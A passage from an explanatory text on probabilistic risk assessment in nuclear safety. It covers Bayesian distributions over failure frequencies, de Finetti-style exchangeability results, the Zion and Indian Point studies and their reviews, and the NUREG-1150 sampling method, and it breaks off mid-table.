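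The mean of that distribution, 1.5/101 or 0.0149, is her probability that the next test will fail. If it does, the first parameter rises to 2.5, and her probability for the test after that becomes 2.5/102, or 0.0245. So the probability of two failures in a row is 0.0149 × 0.0245, or 3.6 × 10⁻⁴. A colleague who treated 0.0149 as a known frequency would square it and get 2.2 × 10⁻⁴.

| Event | Frequency fixed at 0.0149 | Full distribution |
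|---|---|---|
| The next test fails | 0.0149 | 0.0149 |
| The next two tests both fail | 2.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.6 × 10⁻⁴ |
| The next three tests all fail | 3.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ |
| No failure in the next 100 tests | 22% | 35% |
| Five or more failures in the next 100 | 1.7% | 6.2% |

The two columns give the same probability for the next test but differ otherwise. The full distribution makes both a record with no failures and a record with many failures more likely, because the generator's failure frequency may be much lower or much higher than 0.0149. The probabilities of two failures in a row differ by exactly the variance of the distribution, 1.4 × 10⁻⁴, since the average of φ² is the square of the mean plus the variance. Howard's *Uncertainty about Probability* (1988) gives the general rule that the probability of r occurrences in n exchangeable trials depends on the first n moments of the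 distribution, which are the averages of φ, φ², and so on up to φⁿ.

This affects the fault trees that produce a reactor's risk curve. If a plant has two generators of this model with the same unknown failure frequency, an "and" gate that squares 0.0149 understates the chance of losing both by about 40%. This happens even without a shared physical cause, such as bad fuel or a maintenance mistake, because the engineer's uncertainty about the model applies to both generators.

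Howard concludes, to many people's surprise, that seeing a coin land heads must raise a person's probability of heads on the next toss unless they are absolutely sure the coin is fair. Textbooks usually teach that the probability stays the same, because they take the frequency as known.

The theorem guarantees that a suitable p(φ) exists for the engineer but does not help her choose it. With a Beta(1, 1) prior, which treats all frequencies as equally likely, the same 100 tests give a probability of 0.0196 for a failure next time and 5.7 × 10⁻⁴ for two failures in a row. The theorem therefore does not resolve the disagreement over priors described in the last section.

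### From failures to risk curves

A risk curve requires the size of the harm, so a yes-or-no record is too simple. Edwin Hewitt and Leonard Savage (1955), in *Symmetric Measures on Cartesian Products*, extended the theorem to observations of almost any kind. For example, each observation could be the number of people a plant kills in one year, which will nearly always be zero. If an infinite series of such years is exchangeable, it behaves as if someone had drawn a complete distribution of yearly deaths at random, then drawn each year's deaths independently from it.

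Each distribution of yearly deaths determines a curve that gives the chance of at least x deaths in a year, for each x. The mixing distribution, which corresponds to p(φ), is therefore a distribution over whole risk curves, as the level 2 definition of risk requires. The match is not quite exact, because a year's total may include deaths from more than one accident, while a risk curve treats each accident separately. An analyst can remove this difference by recording each year as a list of accidents, with the scenario and death toll of each, because the extended theorem applies to lists as well as numbers.

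Working with whole curves lets small accidents count as evidence about large ones. In the earlier family of two curves, a single accident raised the probability of the upper curve from 0.1 to about 0.53. Even an accident that kills only 10 people has this effect. It triples the estimated mean frequency of an accident that kills 1,000, from 1.9 × 10⁻⁴ to 5.7 × 10⁻⁴ a year, although nobody has seen an accident that large. An analyst who held an independent distribution for each size of accident would have learned nothing about large accidents from a small one.

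That link is itself a belief, which this family of curves expresses by having one doubtful estimate affect all three scenarios equally. If small accidents came from clumsy fuel handling and large ones from earthquakes, the engineer would want a family in which observing the small accident barely changed the far end of the curve.

### Finite series

The theorem can fail for a finite series of trials, and every plant's operating life is finite. Suppose a crew knows that exactly one of two generators has a broken starter, but not which. The two tests are exchangeable, and each has a probability of 1/2 of failing, but they cannot both fail. No mixture of frequencies can reproduce this, because a mixture gives a double failure a probability equal to the average of φ², which is at least 1/4 when the average of φ is 1/2.

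This problem shrinks when the tests are a small part of a longer exchangeable series. Persi Diaconis and David Freedman (1980) worked out how fast in *Finite Exchangeable Sequences*. If an analyst wants to predict k observations from a possible series of n, some mixture gives the probability of every event to within k(k − 1)/2n. The urn example shows why. Drawing k balls with replacement gives the same results as drawing them without replacement unless some ball comes up twice, and the chance of that is at most k(k − 1)/2n. For yes/no trials, they also proved a bound that grows with k instead of its square, so the error is at most 4k/n. This limit is smaller than the first when k is ten or more.

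A fleet of 100 reactors, each running for 40 years, provides 4,000 reactor-years. If these reactor-years are all exchangeable, the error in any prediction about five of them is at most 0.0025. That would satisfy most people predicting ordinary breakdowns. The bound guarantees little for rare accidents, because it limits the absolute error and the probabilities of interest may be far smaller than 0.0025.

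The actual error is usually much smaller than the bound. In a series of 1,000 tests with 15 failures in an unknown order, the exact probability that two given tests both fail is (15 × 14)/(1,000 × 999), or 2.10 × 10⁻⁴. The independent calculation gives 2.25 × 10⁻⁴, which is 7% too high. The bound for two observations from 1,000 is 10⁻³, nearly seventy times the error and larger than the probability itself. So the finite number of trials is rarely the weak point in a risk study, and whether the trials are exchangeable matters much more.

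### Where exchangeability is doubtful

Some events belong to no obvious series. For example, the first plant of a new type, in its first year, has no predecessors that an engineer would readily treat as exchangeable with it. Kaplan recommended a plain probability for one-off events such as his mission to Mars, and Aven (2010) describes the probability-of-frequency approach in the same way. Flage, Aven and colleagues (2014) also take a subjective probability to be an exact assignment, such as 0.3, and treat an event that belongs to an exchangeable sequence as a separate case. For a truly unique event, a distribution over φ adds nothing to the prediction, because the prediction depends only on the distribution's mean.

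Aven and Zio (2011) list several alternatives for people who find a single number too precise for such an event, including imprecise probability, which replaces the number with a range, and possibility theory. A range such as 0.001 to 0.1 reflects thin evidence better than a single number does, but a regulator whose limit is 0.01 cannot tell whether the risk is within the limit without a rule for choosing within the range.

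A more common problem is that systems change. Suppose a valve has failed 8 times in 100 tests, and all 8 failures came in the first 50. An engineer who judges the tests exchangeable must ignore their order, and with the Beta(0.5, 0.5) prior she gets a probability of 0.084 that the valve fails the next test. If she thinks a repair after the fiftieth test made the earlier record irrelevant, she uses only the last 50 tests, and the same prior gives 0.0098. The two figures differ by a factor of more than eight, and the theorem doesn't determine which is right, because they come from different judgements about which tests are alike.

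Aven's example of an ageing offshore oil installation runs the other way. The maintenance staff assign a 10% probability to a leak, using historical data and assuming that a new maintenance programme will work. But over time the wells produce more water, hydrogen sulphide and carbon dioxide, and operators add chemicals to cope with the results, so corrosion becomes more likely. Past years are a poor sample of future ones. An analyst can put a trend into the model and treat only the departures from the trend as exchangeable. This is standard practice and often works, but somebody then has to estimate the trend, usually from the same short record. (AI systems, which developers keep replacing, raise this difficulty in a severe form.)

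Imagining a plant's operation repeated many times requires rules, even if the plant is assumed not to change. Kaplan and Garrick's thought experiment spans millions of years, and real turbines wear out long before that. The experiment therefore has to restore the plant to its present condition repeatedly, and an analyst must decide what counts as that condition.

The family of curves depends on what counts as a repetition, so the analyst must specify this to define the frequency. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a builder left a flaw in the concrete around a reactor, and that any core melt would breach the building if the flaw is there and not otherwise. If every repetition uses the same building, the frequency of a breach per melt is 0 with probability 0.9 and 1 with probability 0.1. If each repetition uses a new building by the same firm, the frequency is 0.1 with certainty. Either way,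 the next melt has a 10% chance of breaching the building. For two melts in the same building, repaired in between to its original state, the first description is right, and the chance of two breaches is 10%. For melts in two buildings whose flaws are independent, the second description is right, and the chance is 1%.

### Howard's definitive number

Ronald Howard, a decision analyst, tried to avoid imaginary repetitions by treating uncertainty about a probability as uncertainty about a "definitive" number, the number a person would assign as the probability if they knew it. To be consistent, the person must then use the mean of their distribution for that number as the probability of a single event. Howard notes that some people suggest the median instead. For the generator that failed once in 100 tests, the median is about 0.0118, a fifth lower than the mean, so an engineer who offered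 bets at the median would expect to lose money according to her own distribution.

In Howard's view, any decision made without further information also depends only on the mean. The rest of the distribution matters when someone could pay for more information. In the licensing example from the last section, the mean accident probability of 1.9 × 10⁻⁴ lowers the plant's value from $100 million a year to $98.1 million. This is just above the $98 million alternative, so a regulator licenses the plant.

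If research could reveal the true frequency before the decision, the regulator could act on it. At 10⁻⁴, which has probability 0.9, the plant is worth $99 million and the regulator goes ahead. At 10⁻³, the plant is worth only $90 million and the regulator chooses the alternative. The average over both cases is $98.9 million, so the research is worth up to $0.8 million a year. A perfect forecast of whether an accident would happen that year would be worth about $1.9 million. This fits Howard's general result that foreknowledge of the event is worth at least as much as knowledge of the definitive number. An analyst who had kept only the mean frequency could calculate the value of the forecast but not the value of the research, which is the one that matters in practice because engineers can study frequencies but nobody can buy a forecast of accidents.

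The weak point is the word "definitive". Someone who knew every relevant fact about a plant, down to each crack and each operator's habits, might assign an accident next year a probability of nearly 0 or nearly 1. The definitive number would then be close to the outcome, and the distinction between the two kinds of foreknowledge would disappear. To get a number like 10⁻⁴, one has to limit the detail considered, and the natural choice is to use the long-run frequency in a series of similar years. Howard's results for repeated events assume exchangeable trials, so his account probably requires the same judgement of similarity as the other accounts.

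### Apostolakis and the model of the plant

In *The Concept of Probability in Safety Assessments of Technological Systems* (1990), George Apostolakis, an engineer whom Kaplan and Garrick had thanked for technical discussions, defended treating probabilities as degrees of belief. He argued that this subjectivist theory suits an entire safety assessment because accidents are rare and analysts have to combine expert opinion with the available statistics. He distinguished models of the physical system from the analyst's state of knowledge about the parameters and assumptions in those models. A failure frequency is one of those parameters. An analyst can be unsure of it in the same way as the strength of a steel beam, so a probability of a frequency is not a belief about a belief.

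Watson (1994), in *The meaning of probability in probabilistic safety analysis*, observed that people often interpret the probabilities in safety studies as measures of physical properties of the installation. A regulator who reads 10⁻⁴ as a measurement will trust it more than one who reads it as a summary of a team of engineers' beliefs. Reniers and Aven (2013), in *How to define and interpret a probability in a risk and safety setting*, complained that few papers in the field explain what their probabilities mean.

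A more practical worry is that a distribution over a parameter covers only the uncertainty inside the model. Suppose the generator has failed 100 times in 10,000 scheduled tests. The engineer's 90% range for the failure frequency is now narrow, from about 0.0084 to 0.0117. But real emergencies often come with floods, and nobody tests a generator in a flood. If one in five starts fails during a flood, the range is far too low for emergencies, even though it is correct for the tests. Apostolakis could answer that a good analyst should be uncertain whether the tests are suitable, and can give some weight to a second model with a higher failure rate. This is sound advice, but it helps only if the analyst has thought of floods.

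### Aven's objection to hidden assumptions

Terje Aven, a Norwegian risk researcher, thinks probabilities of any kind leave out too much. He defines risk as the events A, their consequences C and the uncertainties U about both. Probabilities P are one tool for describing the uncertainties, and the description should also include the background knowledge K behind them. His example is an analyst in the 1970s who puts a 1% probability on a diver in the offshore oil industry developing health problems over the next 30 years. The number could have been a fair summary of what people knew, but many divers became seriously ill, and a reader could not have told from the 1% how poorly anyone understood the effects of diving.

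Aven also describes analysts who decline to use unknown frequencies because they find them hard to interpret for a particular plant and see no benefit in the extra complexity. In his example, a liquefied natural gas plant near Stavanger, the analysts assign a probability of 0.005 to a gas release and 0.3 to immediate ignition. If the gas does not ignite immediately, they assign 0.2 to delayed ignition, which leads to a pool fire with probability 0.4 and otherwise to an explosion. They assume that the pool fire would kill 5 people and the explosion 10. Multiplying along the branches gives a probability of 0.00028 for 5 deaths and 0.00042 for 10. These probabilities are about what will happen at one plant, so no one has to imagine a million copies of it to interpret them.

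The real assessment of this plant is good evidence for his concern about background knowledge. The estimated frequency of accidents with at least 100 deaths rose by a factor of 56 between the first study, done before the detailed engineering, and a later one by the engineering contractor. A distribution around the first estimate would have alerted readers to this possibility only if the analysts had already doubted the assumptions that later changed.

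Aven's direct probabilities have their own drawback, since a single number does not determine how an analyst should revise it after an event. Suppose two analysts both assign a probability of 0.005 to a release at a plant of this kind in a given period. One has little evidence, and her beliefs about a series of such periods correspond to a Beta(0.5, 99.5) distribution. The other has studied a long record from similar plants, and his beliefs correspond to Beta(50, 9950). Then a release occurs. Her probability for the next period roughly triples to 0.0149, while his rises only to 0.0051. Aven would have both analysts write down what they know, and he accepts models with unknown frequencies where analysts can justify them. The written account would explain why the two analysts reacted so differently, but it would not by itself produce the new numbers, which depend on the distribution over the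 frequency.

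## The Zion and Indian Point studies, 1981 to 1985

Garrick's consulting firm, Pickard, Lowe and Garrick, soon applied the method to two nuclear stations near large cities. Zion was 64 km north of Chicago, and Indian Point was on the Hudson River north of New York City. The firm completed the Zion study in 1981 and, with Westinghouse and others, the Indian Point study in 1982. Government laboratories reviewed both in detail, and the Indian Point results became evidence in a long public hearing.

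### Why the owners commissioned full studies

In March 1979, part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. That September the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, petitioned the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to close Indian Point. Harold Denton, who ran the NRC's reactor regulation office, rejected part of the petition but ordered safety improvements at both Indian Point and Zion. He recalled in the NRC's *Discussion of Indian Point Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (1984) that the question was whether these stations accounted for a disproportionate share of the risk to the American public. His staff considered large additions such as core catchers, which would hold melted fuel, and filtered vents for the containment, the strong building around a reactor.

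Denton told the owners to study ways of limiting the harm from a severe accident. He said he "didn't really request a PRA", but the owners chose to answer him with one. A full study made sense for them, because the value of a core catcher depends on how often melted fuel would reach it. Commonwealth Edison, which owned Zion, went beyond what the regulator needed and planned to use the results for training and future design work, according to an article by George Klopp in the files of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The *Indian Point Probabilistic Safety Study* (1982), by the Power Authority of the State of New York and Consolidated Edison, filled twelve volumes.

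### From plant damage to a family of curves

Garrick's firm divided the calculation into stages. The first traced initiating events, such as a broken pipe, to plant damage states, of which Zion had 21. Each state was a category of core melts that would affect the containment in a similar way, such as early melts in which the containment's cooling fans worked but its water sprays did not. The second stage sorted the damage states into release categories according to what would escape from the building. The third estimated how many people each release would harm, given the weather, the population and the evacuation.

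The analysts could write each stage as a table of probabilities, or matrix, and multiply them together:

Φ = φ M C S

Here φ lists the yearly frequencies of the initiating events. M gives the probability that each event leads to each damage state, C the probability that each damage state leads to each release category, and S the probability that each release kills at least a given number of people. The product Φ is a complete risk curve.

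Suppose a plant has 10⁻⁴ core melts a year inside a working containment, and 2 × 10⁻⁷ a year in which coolant escapes through a pipe that leads outside. The containment fails badly enough to cause a large release in 1 of every 10,000 melts of the first kind, and every melt of the second kind causes a large release. The frequency of large releases is therefore 10⁻⁸ + 2 × 10⁻⁷ = 2.1 × 10⁻⁷ a year. If 1 in 20 of them kills at least 100 people, the frequency of accidents with 100 or more deaths is about 10⁻⁸ a year.

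The leak outside the containment causes only 0.2% of the melts in this example but 95% of the large releases. For the real Indian Point plant, *Licensees' Testimony of Dennis C. Bley, Donald F. Paddleford, Thomas E. Potter* (1983) similarly attributed about 95% of the calculated risk of early death to a leak of this kind, although it caused less than 0.5% of core melts. Engineers call it an interfacing-systems leak because it starts where high-pressure reactor piping meets a low-pressure system.

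To turn the single curve into a family, the analyst replaces each uncertain number with one of Kaplan's discrete distributions. Suppose the frequency of the outside leak is 10⁻⁷ with probability 0.8 and 6 × 10⁻⁷ with probability 0.2. The fraction of large releases that kill at least 100 people is 0.025 with probability 0.8 and 0.15 with probability 0.2. If these uncertainties are independent, there are four possible results:

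| Large releases per year | Fraction killing 100 or more | Frequency per year of 100 deaths or more | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.025 | 2.8 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.64 |
| 6.1 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.025 | 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.16 |
| 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.15 | 1.7 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.16 |
| 6.1 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.15 | 9.2 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.04 |

The mean is still about 10⁻⁸, but the analyst can now be 96% confident that the frequency is no higher than 1.7 × 10⁻⁸. Repeating the calculation for other numbers of deaths gives four complete curves. A real study has many more uncertain inputs. Ten inputs with five values each would produce nearly ten million combinations, so Kaplan's method merges similar values after each step to keep the number manageable.

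In *Employing the Risk Sciences to Improve the Performance of Complex Engineered Systems*, Garrick and Johnson (2015) explain how to read the finished chart. If, at 10,000 deaths, the 5% curve is at once in 10,000 years and the 95% curve is at once in 1,000 years, the analyst is 90% confident that the frequency of an accident at least that large is between the two. The analyst is also 95% confident that the frequency is no higher than the value on the 95% curve, though elsewhere Garrick and Johnson loosely write that the analyst is 95% confident that it "is" that value.

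They also give results for an unnamed American nuclear plant. Its mean core damage frequency was about once in 4,300 years, and the 95th percentile was 8.5 times the 5th. The *Reactor Safety Study*'s upper bound on accident frequency was 25 times its lower bound, and the Lewis committee thought even that range was too narrow. Core damage is easier to estimate than deaths, so a narrower range is reasonable, but a factor of 8.5 is still a strong claim about such a rare event. The review of the Zion study showed that correcting one sequence could change the result by more than that factor.

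### The sequence missing from the Zion study

The NRC hired Sandia National Laboratories to look for omissions and questionable judgements in the plant stage of the Zion study, while Brookhaven National Laboratory checked the containment and consequence stages. *Review and Evaluation of the Zion Probabilistic Safety Study*, by Berry, Brisbin and colleagues (1984), judged the plant stage generally comprehensive and competent, but found that the Zion analysts had not calculated the frequency of an important route to a core melt.

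The route begins with the loss of component cooling water, which carries heat away from equipment around the plant. The main coolant pumps have seals around their shafts, and these need cooling. Without component cooling water, the seals depend on the two charging pumps, which need the same water themselves. Each charging pump would run for about 5 minutes, so after about 10 minutes the seals would have no cooling. (Sandia took the 5 minutes from information about similar pumps that it received while preparing Sandia National Laboratories' *Review and Evaluation of the Indian Point Probabilistic Safety Study* (1982).)

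About half an hour later the seals would fail, and the four pumps together could leak 1,200 gallons of reactor coolant a minute. Falling pressure would start the safety injection pumps, which replace lost coolant. They also need component cooling water, and without it they would fail in about 5 minutes. The core would then melt unless the crew restored cooling to the safety injection pumps within about 45 minutes.

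The Zion analysts estimated the frequency of losing component cooling water at 9.4 × 10⁻⁴ a year, although this had never happened at Zion or at any other plant in their data. From the information they had, they believed the charging and safety injection pumps would keep running, so a melt would also require a separate failure. Commonwealth Edison later told the reviewers that both sets of pumps would fail soon after losing their cooling water. Berry and colleagues put the frequency of the resulting melt at about 2 × 10⁻⁴ a year, over twelve times the frequency of the small leak that the Zion analysts had considered the most likely cause of a melt.

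The reviewers' revised list has fourteen leading sequences, grouped here by type:

| Route to a core melt | Frequency per year | Among the Zion study's leading sequences? |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of component cooling water | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | No |
| Loss of outside power, then of component cooling water (five sequences) | 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ | No |
| Small leak, then failure to recirculate coolant | 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ | Yes |
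| Medium and large leaks (three sequences) | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ | Yes |
| Earthquake that cuts off all AC power | 5.6 × 10⁻⁶ | Yes |
| Other electrical failures (three sequences) | 9 × 10⁻⁶ | No |

These frequencies add up to about 3.6 × 10⁻⁴ a year. Sequences that include a loss of component cooling water make up 88% of the total, and the five that the Zion analysts had also considered dominant make up only 9%.

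The family of curves could not have revealed this. The analysts could have assigned any amount of uncertainty to the frequency of losing component cooling water, but the seal leak would have added nothing to the calculated risk because their event tree had no branch for it. Any risk study can miss scenarios, but here the analysts listed the right initiating event and missed what would follow. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission later named pump-seal failure among the problems that risk analysis and plant operation had uncovered since the *Reactor Safety Study*.

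The reviewers' figure was also uncertain. They calculated that the core melt frequency would fall about tenfold if the seals did not leak after losing their cooling. They disagreed with the owner about how many pumps the cooling systems needed, but found that the owner's figures gave much the same results. More seriously, Zion's procedures did not include testing the cooling of the pump rooms. Plant staff promised a test, and the reviewers assumed it was in place. Without it, the core melt frequency could have been fifty times higher, on pessimistic assumptions about how the operators would respond.

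The reviewers thought the Zion analysts had been too pessimistic in assuming that the crew could never restore the main feedwater system after a shutdown. But the analysts had also treated common-cause failures of the high-pressure injection pumps as negligible, and their estimates of human error were optimistic overall. Commonwealth Edison and Garrick's firm corrected several mistakes in the reviewers' draft, but still disagreed with substantial parts of the final version.

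### How wide to make the distributions

Berry and colleagues also criticized how the Zion analysts chose their probability distributions. For most equipment, the analysts took the 5% and 95% limits from the *Reactor Safety Study* and used them as 20% and 80% limits. In effect, they assumed that the earlier experts were overconfident, which fits the Lewis committee's view of the error bands.

The change greatly raises the mean. Take a log-normal distribution whose upper limit is ten times its median. If that limit is the 95th percentile, the mean is 2.7 times the median. If it is the 80th percentile, the 95th percentile rises to 90 times the median and the mean to 42 times. The mean is about sixteen times higher in the second case because it depends heavily on the distribution's upper tail. An analyst who expresses more uncertainty around the same median will therefore report a higher mean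 risk.

The Zion analysts made exceptions to their rule for pipe ruptures, rupture of the reactor vessel and the interfacing-systems leak. Following the rule would have given substantially higher estimates for all three. The reviewers found the results highly sensitive to this choice, and the interfacing-systems leak mattered most for early deaths at Indian Point. The analysts may have had good reason for the exceptions, since a rule that can multiply a mean by sixteen will produce some implausible numbers.

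The review also tested the claim that two analysts with the same evidence should reach the same family of risk curves. The choice of prior generally made little difference to the estimates when the analysts had used Zion's own operating record, but a large difference when they had no such record or did not use it.

Readers also need to know which point on a distribution a quoted figure represents. Berry and colleagues report that the Zion study put the frequency of the interfacing-systems leak at 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ a year, while Bley and colleagues give the study's median as 3 × 10⁻⁸. The first figure is probably a mean. If it is, and the distribution is log-normal, the 95th percentile is about fourteen times the median. Berry and colleagues disliked the model behind the estimate, but their own model also gave about 10⁻⁷.

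### Earthquakes and fires

Most earlier risk studies covered only accidents that start with a failure inside the plant. According to Bley and colleagues, the Zion and Indian Point studies were the only ones they knew of that dealt comprehensively with external events, a category that includes earthquakes, floods, high winds and, by convention, fires inside the plant. At Indian Point's Unit 2, including these events raised the median core melt frequency from 5 × 10⁻⁵ to 1.4 × 10⁻⁴ a year. At Unit 3 it rose from 3 × 10⁻⁵ to 5 × 10⁻⁵. (Subtracting one median from the other does not give the exact contribution of external events, because medians, unlike means, do not add.)

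At Zion, the main earthquake sequence begins with shaking strong enough to cut off outside power and disable the service water pumps. The emergency diesel generators then overheat, and the plant loses all AC power. This sequence makes up less than 2% of the total frequency on the reviewers' list. But because it also disables the containment's fans and sprays, it accounts for over half of the listed early melts with no containment cooling.

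Garrick and Johnson draw a different lesson from another plant, where the estimate of earthquake risk was very uncertain but earthquakes added little to the core damage frequency. They conclude that the earthquake risk needed no further analysis. This is sound for core damage frequency alone, but the Zion figures show why it may not hold for deaths, since a rare cause of melts can be a major cause of the most dangerous ones.

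The reviewers found the Zion earthquake analysis hard to follow. They questioned, for example, the analysts' upper limit on the strength of ground shaking, but accepted the results because all such estimates are so uncertain. They were less satisfied with the fire analysis, which covered only two rooms in detail and did not consider fires that could cause a pump-seal leak. A rough upper estimate was that fires could make early melts without containment cooling seven times as frequent, and the reviewers recommended redoing the fire analysis. Brookhaven National Laboratory's later reassessment of Zion covered only internal events.

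### The curves at the Indian Point hearing

In May 1980, almost two years before it received the owners' study, the NRC had announced a special hearing on Indian Point. Plaine (1983), the NRC's chief lawyer, explains in the memorandum *Indian Point Special Proceeding* that a licensing board would make findings and recommendations, but the commissioners would decide. They asked the board how much risk serious accidents at Indian Point posed, and how this compared with the risk at other American plants.

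Before the hearing, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission wrote in text for an order that its task force expected Denton's improvements to reduce the risk but doubted the reduction was significant compared with the uncertainty in the total risk. The task force had also found no significant difference in risk between the designs of Units 2 and 3, but the owners' study later estimated Unit 2's median core melt frequency at nearly three times Unit 3's.

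The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audited federal programmes for Congress, examined the owners' study in 1983. It reported that many analysts considered the study the state of the art, but that the results were uncertain and hard to compare with those of other studies. The GAO also objected that the study had not identified the precise level of risk, although a family of curves is meant to show that nobody knows that level.

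Bley and colleagues, who had worked on the study for the owners, compared its results with safety goals that the NRC had published a week before their testimony:

| Measure | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of early death within 1 mile, as a fraction of the risk from other accidents | 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻³ |
| Risk of fatal cancer within 50 miles, as a fraction of the risk from other causes | 6.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.4 × 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻³ |
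| Median core melt frequency per year, including external events | 1.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 5.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁴ |

The average American's risk of dying in an accident was about 5 in 10,000 a year. For someone living within a mile of Unit 2, the reactor would therefore add about a 1 in 140 million risk of early death each year, about one-seventieth of the goal. Bley and colleagues argued that margins this large offset the uncertainty.

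Whether they do depends on how wide the family is. Suppose the figure for early deaths at Unit 2 is the median of a log-normal distribution. The chance that the true risk exceeds the goal is then about 0.1% if the 95th percentile is ten times the median, and about 6% if it is a hundred times the median. The commissioners could not have calculated this from the owners' comparison, which gave only one figure for each risk. Still, a margin of seventy leaves room for serious mistakes. The pump-seal leak changed the estimated frequency of melts at Zion roughly tenfold, and an error of that size in the risk of early death would not have used up the margin.

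The core melt result was less favorable. Unit 2's median was above the goal, so by the study's own distribution, the true frequency was more likely than not to exceed it. Bley and colleagues pointed out that both units met the goal if one counted only internal events, although they noted in their own table that the NRC had set no explicit goal for internal events alone. Their better argument was that core melt frequency is a poor guide to public risk, because about 65% of the melt scenarios at Unit 2 and almost 95% at Unit 3 would not release much radioactive material.

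None of these goals dealt directly with the number of people living nearby, which was the reason for singling out Indian Point. The first two measure an average person's risk. If the population around the plant doubled and each person's risk stayed the same, twice as many people would die in an accident, but the plant would still meet both goals by the same margin. A risk curve for total deaths would show the increase.

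The owners compared Indian Point's curves for total deaths with those of other plants, including Biblis B in Germany. They left out external events because few other studies had covered them. This was the only way to compare the same kinds of events across plants, but it excluded those responsible for most of Unit 2's estimated core melts. Beside the curves, the owners reproduced a table of individual risks at many plants, compiled by the NRC's staff. The staff had put a warning at the top about large uncertainties and differing methods. The owners added figures for Indian Point that mixed some means in with the medians.

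The hearing lasted 55 days and produced over 15,000 pages of transcript, with testimony from about 221 witnesses. The licensing board sent its recommendations to the commissioners in October 1983. In comments filed with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission in August 1984, Consolidated Edison said the board had unanimously found that the plants posed no undue risk to the public. According to the company, even the chairman, James Gleason, who had dissented on other grounds, agreed that the risks of early death and cancer were a very small fraction of the risks people already faced. Consolidated Edison was an interested party, but if its account is right, the board's conclusion depended on the large gap between the plants' risks and existing ones. A single curve could have supported that conclusion just as well, provided the board believed the curve was roughly in the right place.

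The commissioners were still undecided in September 1984, when they asked the NRC's staff to explain the risk study and the uncertainty in its results. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Comments on Staff Briefing Concerning Indian Point Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (1984) pointed out that the case had by then been going on for five years. Frank Rowsome, the staff's main witness, argued that differences in design could affect the risk at least as much as differences in population. Most similar plants had three to six pipes that could cause an interfacing-systems leak, but each Indian Point unit had only one. Each unit also had three diesel generators, rather than the more common two, and the site had three gas turbines for additional power.

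Rowsome's argument relied more on the list of scenarios than on the curves. The list had already led the staff and the owners to agree, in the autumn of 1982, on what to do about the main sources of risk. Garrick and Johnson describe a two-unit plant where engineers used such a list in the same way during design, correcting the largest contributors after each of several assessments. By the fourth assessment, the calculated core melt frequency was 6% of the original figure.

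The commissioners issued their decision in May 1985. Among other things, they told the staff to study whether high winds could damage the buildings that housed Unit 2's diesel generators and controls, or knock down nearby structures whose debris would hit those buildings (Chilk, 1985, *Staff Requirements*).

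## The percentile bands of NUREG-1150, 1990

In 1985, the NRC began its own study of the risk from five nuclear plants: Surry, Zion, Sequoyah, Peach Bottom and Grand Gulf. The work took almost five years and cost $17 million. The final report, *Severe Accident Risks* (1990), is usually known by its number, NUREG-1150. It was meant to update the estimates in the 1975 *Reactor Safety Study* and to answer the criticism that the earlier study had understated its uncertainty. The analysts calculated a family of 200 risk curves for Surry but printed only four summary curves, because a chart with all 200 was hard to read.

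### One sample out of 200

Many inputs to the Surry calculation were uncertain, from the failure rate of a diesel generator to the pressure at which the containment would break. The NRC's analysts drew one value at random for every uncertain input, ran the calculation, and repeated this 200 times, instead of using Kaplan's short lists of values. They used Latin hypercube sampling, which divided each input's distribution into 200 equally probable slices and drew one value from each. With ordinary random sampling, 200 draws would miss an input's top slice about 37% of the time.

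Each sample gives one complete risk curve, and each curve has a probability of 1 in 200. The NRC's *An Example Risk Calculation*, an appendix to the report, follows sample 4 from a power cut to the deaths it might cause. It starts with one combination of events that would melt the core:

| Event | Value in sample 4 |
|---|---|
| The plant loses outside power | 0.0994 per year |
| The reactor's own diesel generator fails to start | 0.0133 |
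| The neighbouring reactor's generator works | 0.966 |
| The generator that the two reactors share fails to start | 0.0133 |
| Nobody restores outside power within an hour | 0.44 |
| Nobody gets a failed generator running within an hour | 0.90 |
| The reactor's relief valves close properly | 0.973 |
| A relief valve on the steam side sticks open | 0.0675 |
| Operators fail to open the valve to a backup water tank | 0.0762 |

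Multiplying these gives 3.4 × 10⁻⁸ per year. The same accident sequence has 215 other combinations, and together they happen 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ times per year. Adding similar sequences brings the frequency of this type of blackout in sample 4 to 4.8 × 10⁻⁷ per year, a tenth of the average over all 200 samples.

Power usually returns in time to save the reactor vessel, but in the path the NRC follows it does not, and many hours later the molten fuel penetrates the concrete floor of the containment.

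The samples produced far too many releases to analyse one by one. At Surry, 11,771 of them were too small to cause any early deaths. The analysts sorted the releases into 52 groups, according to how many early deaths and cancers they could cause and whether people would have time to leave, and used one average release to represent each group.

For each group, a computer program calculated the harm in about 2,500 weather trials. Each trial combined a wind direction, which determines who is under the plume, with a sequence of hourly weather from the site's records. The release in the example belongs to a group that causes an average of 113 cancer deaths and no early deaths. The chance that it causes more than 100 cancer deaths is only about 10%, but a few trials with bad weather raise the average.

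### The formula and its two layers

In sample n, the yearly frequency of accidents that kill more than X people is:

Fₙ(X) = Σₖ fₙₖ Pₖ(X)

Here fₙₖ is the frequency of release group k in that sample, and Pₖ(X) is the probability, given the range of possible weather, that the release kills more than X people. For example, a group that occurs 3 × 10⁻⁶ times a year and kills more than 100 people in 10% of the weather adds 3 × 10⁻⁷ a year to the curve at 100 deaths. Adding the contributions of all 52 groups gives one point on the curve, and repeating this for other values of X gives the rest.

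The frequency of each release group comes from multiplying along the stages of the accident, much as in the Zion study:

fₙₖ = Σₕ Σᵢ Σⱼ fₙ(h) Pₙ(h→i) Pₙ(i→j) Pₙ(j→k)

| Term | Meaning | Layer |
|---|---|---|
| fₙ(h) | Yearly frequency of initiating event h | Aleatory, with a value that is epistemically uncertain |
| Pₙ(h→i) | Fraction of those events that lead to plant damage state i | Aleatory, with a value that is epistemically uncertain |
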